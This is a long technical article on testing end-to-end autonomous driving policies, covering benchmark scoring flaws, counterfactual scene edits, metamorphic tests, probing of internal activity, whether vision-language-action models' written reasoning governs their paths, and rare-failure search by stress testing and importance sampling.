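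Correcting the calculations reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because every second a car spent stationary still counted as comfortable. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length instead of into seconds, so that standing still no longer raised the score. The correlation fell to 0.06. VAD dropped from first to fifth in comfort among the eight policies, and the language-model policy Orion rose from seventh to first.

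The low correlation shows that the repair removed the reward for standing still, as intended, but it doesn't establish that the new score matches what passengers feel. In a separate check, faster models tended to score lower on comfort, as one would expect, but with eight models this is only suggestive. The original score had also implied that better driving was less comfortable. The corrected score no longer showed this when models were compared at similar speeds.

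### Taking the test apart

Any part of the test software that can change the car's steering, speed or route information may be helping the policy. A tester can find many of these faults by switching off one such part at a time and rerunning the same routes. The order can matter. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues matched the navigation only after removing the steering substitution, so their results don't show what matching alone would have done.

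Some helpers are part of the product. TF++ has a hand-written rule that stores a detected stop sign and brakes for it after the road marking has left the camera's view. Jaeger and colleagues found that this rule raised TF++'s driving score from 60 to 70. If the rule ships with the car, the car should be judged by the score with the rule, while the score without it shows how well the network handles stop signs. Bench2Drive's steering substitution is different because a customer's car might not have it.

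Trivial baselines, such as blind probes, also show which routes are too easy. The constant-speed probe passed two of the ten routes. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner driving from memory alone completed 21 of 220 closed-loop routes (about 10%) without an infraction. After the audit's corrections, UniAD's success rate on Bench2Drive's 220 routes was 11%. A tester should report which routes a baseline passes and judge policies mainly on the others.

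Before any driving starts, the tester should check that the navigation inputs in the test match those in the training data, by plotting how far ahead the markers lie in each and comparing where the commands change. Once they match, the tester should deliberately create a mismatch, for example by moving a marker one lane to the left. If the car then drives into an occupied lane, the policy is following the marker rather than the road.

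These comparisons mean little without repeat runs. Bulat and colleagues found that identical runs matched exactly until the car hit something, after which the physics engine produced different results. Some drivers are also more repeatable than others. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared three runs of a hard-braking route. A rule-based expert drove at exactly the same speeds each time, while the speeds of an expert trained by trial and error varied substantially.

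Training also adds variation. *MOVER* (2026) reports driving scores of 89.5 and 87.4 over 220 routes for two networks that differed only in their random seed. Codevilla and colleagues compared two such networks in dense traffic and found that one crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other stopped too much and ran out of time. Scoring rules can change results even more. Wang and colleagues report that one model scores 65.9 or 73.9 on Bench2Drive, depending on whether the driving score includes penalties for driving slowly.

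A tester who wants to know whether a helper matters should keep the trained network and the scoring rules fixed, and run each route several times with the helper and several times without it. If turning the helper off changes the score by two points, but scores from identical runs differ by five, the tester can't yet tell whether the helper matters.

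## How can perception, lane keeping and decisions be tested when the policy does not report them separately?

When a policy fails and the test software is not to blame, developers can't work out what to fix from the path alone. Testers can narrow down the cause by changing the scene and watching the path, checking rules about how the path should change, reading the network's internal activity or, if the policy writes out its reasoning, editing that text.

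### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can isolate a fault from behaviour alone by controlling what the policy's sensors receive and recording what the policy does. Suppose a policy drives over a crossing at dusk without slowing for a pedestrian in dark clothing who is waiting at the kerb. Either it failed to detect the pedestrian, or it detected them and failed to yield.

A tester can rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary visibility and right of way independently. For visibility, the pedestrian wears dark or bright clothing. For right of way, the road has either a zebra crossing, where the car must yield, or no markings, where the pedestrian must wait. The tester also runs both roads without a pedestrian, because the stripes alone may slow the car. Here are invented results for three policies, as the lowest speed in km/h near the crossing:

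| Policy | Road | No pedestrian | Dark clothing | Bright clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zebra crossing | 48 | 48 | 5 |
| A | No markings | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| B | Zebra crossing | 48 | 42 | 42 |
| B | No markings | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| C | Zebra crossing | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| C | No markings | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Policy A yields correctly to a pedestrian in bright clothing but doesn't respond at all to one in dark clothing, so it probably didn't detect the pedestrian in dark clothing. Policy B slows by 6 km/h whatever the pedestrian is wearing and whether or not the pedestrian has right of way. Because it responds even to dark clothing but doesn't slow more when the pedestrian has right of way, the fault is in yielding.

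Policy C could have either fault. The tester can next put the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, in the same dark clothing. If policy C brakes, it can detect such a pedestrian at least there, and a fault in yielding becomes more likely. If it drives on, the tester still can't tell which fault it has. Policy B may be slowing for any upright object, which the tester can check by replacing the pedestrian with a post of the same height.

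Lane keeping can be tested the same way. The tester can shift the painted lines 40 cm to the left and leave the kerb and the route marker where they were. If the path also shifts by 40 cm, the policy is following the paint. If the path doesn't move, the policy is following something else, and the tester can move the kerb and the marker one at a time.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built matched CARLA scenes on this principle in *VLADriveBench*. In one pair, a pedestrian crosses the same road at the same speed in both scenes, but is in the car's path when the car arrives in one and has just cleared it in the other.

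A tester working with real images has to edit the recording. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used an image model to erase a pedestrian from each of 246 recorded scenes in Singapore and compared the plans of six policies with and without the pedestrian. The human-driven car was standing still in most recordings, so the researchers also ran the policies with the input speed set to 4 or 8 metres per second, for a total of 4,428 cases. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's presence was a reason to change the plan.

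The policies changed their plans usefully in 15 of the 787 cases, or 1.9%. A change counted as useful if the plan moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Those thresholds are fairly strict, but the median gain in clearance was at most 3 cm for any policy. Poor visibility probably doesn't explain this, because a separate object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images.

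Changing only the speed input creates a contradiction, since the images still show the view from a stationary car. At the recorded speeds, where there is no contradiction, one of 53 plans changed usefully. That is the same rate, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 10%. The test is also open-loop, so a policy might still brake later. And it can't separate the two faults in the pedestrian example, because a policy that never responds is like policy C.

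It does expose policies that are safe for the wrong reason. DiffusionDrive, told that it was moving at 8 metres per second, planned a collision with the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases, against 40.5% for SimLingo. But with the pedestrian erased, the rates at which their plans crossed the same spot were 9.2% and 36.6%. DiffusionDrive mostly avoids pedestrians by planning short paths, about half as long as the human's. (SimLingo learned to drive in CARLA, so real images put it at a disadvantage.)

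Testers should measure how much the path changes rather than how much a benchmark score changes. On nuScenes, where even networks with no view of the scene score well, erasing the pedestrian changed the policies' score, their displacement error, by at most 7 cm.

### Rules about how the output should change

Metamorphic testing also needs only inputs and outputs. A tester often doesn't know the right steering angle for an image, but can say how it should relate to the angle for an edited version. Light fog should hardly change the steering angle. Mirroring an image of an empty single-lane road should reverse the angle. Adding a stopped car to the lane should never make the planned path faster.

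The best-known early example for driving is *DeepTest*, by Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018). They applied nine kinds of edit, including blur, fog, rain and rotation, to the images used by three of the top networks from a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. Since no network steers exactly like the human, they allowed some error:

(θ_human − θ_edited)² ≤ λ · MSE_original.

Here θ_edited is the network's steering angle for the edited image, MSE_original is its mean squared error on the unedited images, and λ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. If a network is typically 3 degrees off and λ is 5, the test allows it to be up to 6.7 degrees off on an edited image. Tian and colleagues found thousands of violations, but the count depends on λ. Each violation concerns a single image, so it doesn't show that the car would leave its lane.

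Later work replaced simple filters with generative models. DeepRoad, also from 2018, used a generative network to produce the edited scenes and added a check for invalid input images. *AutoMT* (2025) automates metamorphic testing with several language-model agents, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) combines a generative model with a simulated copy of the driving environment.

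The hard part is choosing a rule that is true. Yang and colleagues also darkened their images, with a blue tint and some noise, and argued that lighting should not change what a driver does. All six policies broke this rule badly. Erasing a pedestrian near the car's path moved their plans only 23% to 47% as far as darkening the image did. But a careful driver may well slow down in the dark, so I would use a weaker rule, that the plan should be no faster than by day. Three policies broke even that rule. DiffusionDrive planned 37% faster in the dark, SimLingo 16% and LTF, another camera-based policy, 12%. The tester in the pedestrian example changed the clothing and not the lighting because darkness can also make a policy drive faster without affecting whether it detects anyone.

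Rules that require no change have another weakness, which is that a blind policy satisfies them. Yang and colleagues checked whether plans stayed the same after they erased a pedestrian who required no reaction, and scored this as

exp(−D / 0.5 m),

where D is the average distance between the two plans. SimLingo scored 0.44, which is what a constant shift of 41 cm would give, and Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, scored 0.84, equivalent to 9 cm. But a policy that can't detect pedestrians at all would score a perfect 1. Each rule of this kind therefore needs a partner that requires a change, such as slowing down when the pedestrian steps into the lane.

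Unrealistic edits cause false alarms, which can outnumber real failures when those are rare. If 3% of 10,000 edits are unrealistic in a way that always makes the policy fail, and the policy really fails on 1% of the rest, the tester gets 300 false alarms and 97 real failures.

Yang and colleagues controlled for this in two ways. First, they ran the separate detector on the edited images. It still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images from which they had erased one. It found the pedestrian in only 90% of the darkened images, so some of those edits may have hidden a person the policy was supposed to detect. When they kept only the edits that passed the detector's check, erasing the pedestrian still moved the plans only 0.30 to 0.64 times as much as darkening did. Second, they pasted patches of generated road onto empty road, where the edit should make no difference. These patches moved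 the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did, which estimates how much of the measured effect comes from the editing itself.

An erased object can also leave traces outside its outline. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* compared three removal tools and chose one that also erases shadows, reflections and glare. It still had to discard some scenes, such as those where the red glow of a removed car's tail lights remained on the road. A policy that brakes for that glow may be behaving sensibly.

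### Reading internal activity

Testers with access to a policy's internals can look there for intermediate results. This is easiest with a policy like UniAD, which already has readable outputs, although its planner may not use the information in them. In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues suggested that UniAD scored low without steering help because its planner makes little use of its perception and prediction features, even though it handles both tasks well. They did not present this explanation as a measured result.

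An experiment published the following month partly supports them. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) left UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with hand-written ones. These planners use only UniAD's outputs, such as tracked objects, forecasts and the drivable area, along with the car's motion and the navigation command. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds photorealistic scenes from real recordings and inserts other cars.

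UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of those, the best hand-written planner completed the route, so UniAD's outputs contained enough information to avoid the crash. In 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning caused the crash. In the remaining 20, the hand-written planner neither hit a car nor finished the route. The difference between the planners was largest for stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenarios and the hand-written one in 13.

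Look attributes the 31 crashes to the planner. That is probably right for most of them, but although the two planners share a perception network, the network receives different images once their paths diverge. The hand-written planner also started more slowly, which may have given the network more time to detect the other car. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the hand-written planner's advantage was largest in the scenarios where the two drove at similar speeds.

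For a monolithic policy, the tester can try to construct the missing output with a linear probe. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a standard method for measuring what a network has learned. The tester freezes the network, runs it on thousands of labelled scenes and records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. A simple classifier then learns weights *w* and an offset *b* so that

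*w* · *h* + *b*

is positive when there is a pedestrian ahead and negative when there isn't. If this works on new scenes, the layer contains information about pedestrians in an easily readable form.

A policy may not use the information that a probe can read from its features. Suppose a layer has two numbers, where *h₁* is 1 if there are stripes on the road and *h₂* is 1 if there is a pedestrian, and the rest of the network plans a speed of 50 − 40*h₁*. A probe can detect the pedestrian from *h₂* without error, but the pedestrian has no effect on the speed. Something similar can easily happen in a network like UniAD. Its developers train it to detect objects, so its features must contain information about them, but the planner only has to imitate human drivers, and their current speed is often enough to predict their next few seconds. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion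 Driving Planners* (2026) gives the same warning about probes in general, and adds that results depend on how powerful the probe is.

A powerful probe may learn to detect pedestrians by itself, since the image already contains the information. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much of its accuracy comes from this. The labelled scenes also need to include crossings without pedestrians and pedestrians away from crossings, or the probe may just learn to detect crossings. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent pedestrians, because the network may store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

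Attribution maps instead start from the output and estimate how much each part of the image contributed to the path, for example by calculating how much the steering angle would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A map that highlights the pedestrian gives better evidence than a probe does that the policy used the pedestrian, but it doesn't show how the policy interpreted the pedestrian. It also describes only small changes to one image. Testers should check it by editing the highlighted region, as Bojarski and colleagues did with PilotNet in 2017. Shifting only the regions that their map marked as important changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had a much smaller effect.

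The most direct test of whether a policy uses a feature is to change the feature. Given a probe for pedestrians, a tester can replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which moves the activity just far enough for the probe to be undecided, and a little further to make it report no pedestrian. The rest of the network then plans a path from *h*′. If the planned speed rises, the policy was using something in that direction. The tester should also move *h* by the same distance in random directions, because any large disturbance may change the path.

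Changing a network's internal activity along the directions found by probes can change its behavior, in at least some networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read the plans of an agent that pushes boxes in a puzzle game, then added the probes' directions to the agent's internal activity. The agent formed and carried out the worse plan that the researchers had chosen for it. There is less evidence for driving, though *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites work that used a related technique, sparse autoencoders, to interpret or control a car's motion. If the behavior doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the network may store the same information in several places.

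### Does the path follow the written reasoning?

Vision-language-action models write out what they detected and decided, but this text may not affect the path they produce. To find out whether it does, the tester needs to replace the text before the model produces the path and see whether the path changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

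In an early experiment, Song and others (2025) compared models trained with and without different kinds of input. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* reports that the models could still plan well without written reasoning, or even without images, but got worse without the input text that accompanied the images. This shows that the models didn't need to learn to write reasoning to plan well, but it doesn't show whether a model that writes reasoning follows it.

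*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* tested that by editing the text of four trained models and measuring how far the path moved. Any change of wording might move it a little, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. Their measurements give these percentages of the camera effect:

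| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% |
| Orion | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA and Orion respond more to whether there is text than to what it means. An instruction to do something different affected Orion no more than a paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responds consistently to a changed decision, but its path moves by an average of just 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres when the cameras are blank. Orion's figures come from a different dataset from the others.

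Nguyen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about Orion and Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA. Orion's text looked very reliable when they compared it with its driving. The stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched the action in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Then they took a text that Orion had written before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned path at 82% of steps, by 44 cm on average. The same words in random order shortened it at 81% of steps, by 43 cm. Repeating the single word "depicts" had the largest effect, shortening the path at 90% of steps, by 85 cm. So the text affects Orion's path, but not through its meaning. The text and driving probably agreed earlier because both respond to the same images.

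Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead slowed the model, so that it travelled 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. On another empty road, it got stuck in all four trials while writing about imaginary speed bumps and animals. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. This result is useful to a tester because it traces the failure to the text.

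It also means that false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. NVIDIA trained the model on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect it to rely less on text when the images are familiar.

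That may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 different texts calling for incompatible actions in a real recorded scene, and the model's path didn't change. They tried this on only one scene, so I give it less weight than the other two experiments. They also report that, across 13 models, accuracy in answering questions about cause and effect in traffic is unrelated to accuracy in predicting paths, with a correlation of −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

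Editing the image tests whether the text and the path both respond to the scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* reports that when the object a model had named as its reason was erased, the new text never mentioned it, but the path did not always follow the new text. Even on unedited images, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side its text had announced in only 71 of 155 cases, about what chance would give, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, because a car that moves left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane can end up on either side.

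Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, did the reverse and painted hazards into 66 real scenes, such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars in the wrong lane. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate in 16.9% of cases and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate for the right reason in only 4.6%. In one case, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. A model the researchers trained for consistency scored 7.6% on the combined measure. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five of the 66 scenes compared with three. None of the models had seen generated images in training, which may have lowered all the scores.

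Foutter and colleagues also explain why agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that the text determined the path. The two would always agree if it did, but they can also agree when the model computes the path in another way and the text only describes it afterwards. A contradiction is therefore more informative than agreement. If a model writes that it will yield to a pedestrian and drives on, the pedestrian was at least detectable from its inputs, and the tester can concentrate on why it didn't yield.

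### Working back from one crash

Suppose a policy hits the stopped car in a simulator at dusk. A tester can combine these methods, starting with those that need the least access:

1. Repeat the run several times to find out how often the policy crashes.
2. Go back to a moment when braking would still have worked, erase the stopped car and compare the planned paths. If they are the same, the policy wasn't responding to the car at that moment. If the original path was slower, it was responding, but too weakly or too late.
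3. Keep the dusk and make the stopped car easier to see, for example by painting it white. If the policy now brakes, it probably had trouble detecting the car. If it doesn't, either fault is still possible.
4. If the policy has readable outputs, check whether they include the stopped car, and give them to a hand-written planner from the same moment. If that planner stops, the outputs were good enough and the learned planner is the main suspect. If it crashes too, give it the car's true position. If it then stops, the outputs were at fault.
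5. If the policy has no such outputs but the tester can access its internals, train a probe for stationary cars and add that feature to the layer's activity. If the policy brakes, the later part of the network can respond to a stopped car, and the earlier part probably failed to supply the information.
6. If the policy writes out its reasoning, insert a sentence about a stopped car ahead. Braking is informative only if shuffled words don't have the same effect.

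Look did not try the true positions in step 4, so 131 of the 182 crashes remain unexplained. Even that step can be inconclusive, because a hand-written planner that crashes with perfect information may be a poor planner. Step 5 is also inconclusive if the policy doesn't brake, because the added feature may not resemble anything the network normally produces.

If a monolithic policy writes no text and the tester can't inspect its internals, the sequence ends at step 3. The tester can report that the policy brakes for a white car at dusk but not for a dark one, so the developers know what kind of driving data to collect. If the policy brakes for neither car, the tester can't tell whether it failed to detect them or detected them and drove on.

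## How are rare failures found in simulation?

Good policies rarely crash, so a tester might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles on public roads before seeing enough crashes to trace their causes. In a simulator, the tester controls what happens on each drive, so the problem becomes choosing which of the countless possible drives to run.

### Scenarios as lists of numbers

To search systematically, a tester describes a scenario as a list of numbers, *x*. For the stopped car, the list might contain its distance, its position across the lane, its brightness and the height of the sun. Each list has a probability *p*(*x*), which is how often that situation occurs in ordinary traffic. It also has a severity *f*(*x*), which the simulator measures after the policy has driven through the scenario.

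A common severity measure is minimum time to collision. At each moment, the simulator divides the gap to the other road user by the speed at which the gap is closing, and keeps the smallest value from the run. At 50 km/h, a stopped car 60 metres ahead is 4.3 seconds away. A run whose minimum is half a second was nearly a crash, and that information can guide a search in a way that a record of "no crash" can't.

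In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) described a drive among five other cars on about two kilometres of motorway as a list of each car's starting position, heading and speed, plus 404 numbers that set how the other drivers behave. The choice of severity measure affected which failures they found. They used time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, which gives lower values for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions, so sideswipes were frequent among their most dangerous runs.

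With such a description, a tester can look for a failure or estimate how often failures occur. Finding a failure takes only one *x* at which the car crashes, however unlikely that *x* is. Estimating the failure rate means adding up the probability of every *x* at which it crashes. Developers need examples of failures to know what to fix, and the failure rate to decide whether the policy is ready for release. A search that finds 500 crashes doesn't give them the rate, because all 500 might require a coincidence that happens once a century.

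### Searching for a crash

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used a typical search loop on Baidu Apollo, a modular system:

1. Start from a seed scenario, such as a right turn at traffic lights.
2. Make copies and change what the other vehicles do in each.
3. Run every copy, and record a failure if the car collides, gets stuck or doesn't complete its route.
4. Score how close each run came to one of those failures.
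5. Keep the highest-scoring scenarios and go back to step 2.

Researchers ran 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. When they patched four of the causes, the failures from those four disappeared. The total is equal to 2.5% of the tests, but this is not Apollo's failure rate, because the testing loop favoured scenarios likely to cause failures.

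Kim and colleagues built their seeds by reading Apollo's planning code, which lists the driving situations it distinguishes and the permitted switches between them. A monolithic policy has no such code, but the rest of the loop needs only a simulator and the car's behaviour, so it works on any design.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2026) applies a search of this kind to both end-to-end and modular systems in CARLA. Its tool, Foresee, starts from drives that went well. It looks for moments when another road user crossed the car's path or came close to it, cuts out a short scenario around each of the riskiest moments, and reruns it with small changes. For example, it may replace the nearest car with a faster model or alter its steering. Since a full CARLA test can take several minutes, rerunning only the dangerous part saves a lot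 of time.

Foresee found 38% more failures than the same procedure with moments chosen by an earlier failure predictor, and 129% more than with moments chosen at random. The absolute gain was modest, adding at most 6.7% to the failures already known. Some of the new crashes may also be implausible, because Foresee picks the other car's steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, which includes swerves that drivers almost never make. Naziri and Stocco treat any change that CARLA permits as realistic.

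A policy's known weaknesses can also direct the search, as *SPHINX* (2026) recommends. If a policy has braked for a white car at dusk but not for a dark one, the tester should spend more runs on dark cars. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, though. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), methods that hunt for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the space where failures occur. (Even a very long search skips the values between those it tried, which is one reason for attempting proofs.)

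### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second learning agent to cause crashes by disturbing the simulation step by step. The agent gets a higher reward for causing a crash than for failing to, but a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, so it should learn the most likely path to a crash.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial self-driving truck's planner. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway, and the agent adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives it. The errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is two metres. The agent's reward is

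- log *p*(*a*) at each step, where *a* is the error it has just added;
- 0 at the end if the truck crashed;
- −α − *c* · *d* at the end if it did not, where *d* is the closest the two vehicles came, and α and *c* are constants that the tester sets.

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of errors. Under a normal distribution, one error of three standard deviations lowers this sum as much as nine errors of one standard deviation, so the agent can replace a single large error with a run of small ones. The *c* · *d* term rewards it for getting closer even before it has caused a crash. The constant α sets the weight of a crash relative to the improbability of the errors. In tuning runs, raising α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs that crashed from 45% to 96%, but the errors involved became much less probable.

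Random sampling from the same error distribution produced no crashes in 2,000 runs. The trained agent caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on random error sequences, then repeatedly retrains it on the most dangerous 30% of the sequences it generates. This method caused crashes in about 3% of 300 runs.

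The second method's error sequences, however, were far more probable than the agent's, about as probable as ordinary random ones, and more varied. The agent mostly repeated one pattern of errors. Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely failure, but here it found an unlikely one very efficiently. A tester could use it to get a first crash quickly, then switch methods to find other failures.

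Some crashes found this way aren't worth fixing. Avoiding four of the nine that the diffusion method caused would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of.

The agent can disturb the list of positions that the truck's planner receives. A monolithic policy has no such list, so the agent has to control the other road users, the weather or the image itself. The probability of a disturbance is also harder to estimate when it changes a million pixels.

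### Importance sampling

In plain random sampling, the tester draws scenarios from ordinary traffic and uses the share that fail to estimate the failure rate. According to O'Kelly and colleagues, estimating a failure probability *P* this way to within a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(*P*ε²) runs. For an error of 10%, that is 250,000 runs if the probability is 4 in 10,000, and 100 million if it is one in a million.

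Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing scenarios from a different distribution *q*, in which dangerous situations are common, and then correcting for it. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[*xᵢ* fails] · *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where 1[*xᵢ* fails] is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The fraction *p*/*q* is the likelihood ratio, and it serves as the weight of each failure. If the tester made a situation 400 times as common as it is in traffic, each crash in it counts as 1/400 of a crash.

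In an invented example, a policy never crashes in ordinary driving, crashes 10% of the time when the car ahead brakes hard, and crashes 30% of the time when it meets a stopped car at dusk. Each of these two situations has a 0.001 probability of occurring in a run, so the true crash probability is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0004. The tester doesn't know this, and simulates 1,000 runs in which both situations are 400 times as common as normal.

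| Situation | Share in traffic | Share in test | Weight | Runs | Expected crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.8% | 20% | 4.99 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard braking ahead | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Stopped car at dusk | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 400 | 120 | 0.3 |

The policy crashes in 160 of the 1,000 runs, but the weighted total is 0.4 crashes, and dividing that by 1,000 gives the correct crash rate of 0.0004. The standard error is about 7% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need around 480,000 runs to be as precise, and 1,000 such runs would have a 67% chance of producing no crash.

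### A confident underestimate

The method depends on *q* covering the situations in which the policy fails. Suppose the tester expects crashes only from hard braking and gives it 80% of the runs, but gives the stopped car at dusk only 0.01%, a tenth of its share in traffic. A test of 1,000 runs then has a 97% chance of including no crash at dusk. The tester sees about 80 crashes from hard braking, each with a weight of 0.00125, and estimates the crash probability at 0.0001, with a 95% interval from about 0.00008 to 0.00012. The true probability is four times the estimate and far outside the interval.

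The other 3% of tests include a crash at dusk. That crash has a weight of 10, which by itself raises the estimate to about 0.01, or 25 times the true value. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the whole test, but almost every individual test gives an estimate that is too low and looks precise. A standard check is whether the weights of all runs, including those without failures, average about 1. Here they would average 0.999 even if the dusk scenario never came up, so the check would not reveal the problem.

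A partial remedy is to draw a fixed share of the scenarios from ordinary traffic, which limits the weights. If half the runs are ordinary, no weight exceeds 2. This prevents the extreme overestimates, but in the example a test of 1,000 runs would still have an 85% chance of missing every crash at dusk. To find these crashes, the tester needs many more runs or some other reason to suspect dusk.

### A motorway test of a camera-based policy

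O'Kelly and colleagues learned the sampling distribution *q* with the cross-entropy method, which starts with ordinary traffic, runs a batch of scenarios, shifts *q* toward those with the lowest time to collision, and repeats. They fitted their model of ordinary traffic to recordings of a Californian motorway and rendered the road in a game engine.

One of the two tested policies was an end-to-end network based on NVIDIA's 2016 design, which received camera images and laser data. After 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, the learned distribution placed other cars to box in the policy's car and made the cars behind it about 20% faster. It produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per 100,000 drives, with standard errors, from 50,000 runs of each method.

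| Event counts as dangerous if time to collision falls to | Importance sampling | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45 ± 14 | 68 ± 11 |

O'Kelly and colleagues regard the importance-sampling estimates as better calibrated because their standard errors are mostly smaller. But all four are lower than the plain estimates, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. The learned distribution may have neglected some kinds of danger, though the pattern could also be due to chance, since all four rows come from the same runs. For their other policy, which drove by laser alone, they also made 1.3 million plain runs, which give a better basis for comparison. There, the importance-sampling estimates were lower at three of four thresholds, again by up to 2.5 standard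 errors, and higher at the rarest.

### Changing only the critical moments

Importance sampling becomes harder as drives get longer. Each time the tester makes another driver's action more likely than in normal traffic, this multiplies the run's weight by another factor. If 100 actions are each 10% more likely, the run's weight is 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00007. Small differences between runs then produce very large differences in weight, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

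In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues let most of the traffic in a simulated motorway drive behave normally. Each second, their software multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a vehicle could make by the chance that it would lead to a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. Only the vehicle with the highest total departs from normal behaviour, and only when a crash is possible. This altered about 1.5% of the manoeuvres near the car being tested.

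For the safer of two simulated cars, 4.6% of the 400-metre tests ended in a crash before weighting. After weighting, the rate was one crash in about 1.5 million miles, so the average crash had a weight of about 3.5 millionths. The method needed 23,200 tests to match the precision of 141 million plain simulation tests.

The software needs a stand-in for the car under test to work out which manoeuvres are dangerous. Feng and colleagues used standard models of human driving as the stand-in. This worked even for a car that had learned to drive by trial and error, but both cars they tested were simple decision-making models. A camera-based policy may crash because of low sun or an unusual paint colour, which a model of human car-following doesn't represent. The software would then oversample aggressive drivers and could badly underestimate the crash rate, as in the dusk example.

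In 2023, Feng, Liu and others took a further step in *Nature* by training the other vehicles with dense reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would train these vehicles on every moment of traffic, nearly all of it uneventful. The dense version trains them only on the dangerous moments. Liu and Feng (2024) explain why this helps in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. If the uneventful moments contribute nothing to learning on average, removing them reduces the variance of the training signal without changing its average. If one moment in 10,000 matters, the variance can fall by a factor of 10,000 or more. The tester still has to identify the dangerous moments correctly.

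In a 2023 study, researchers drove real automated cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks in Michigan. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that this method cut the test miles required by 99.99%.

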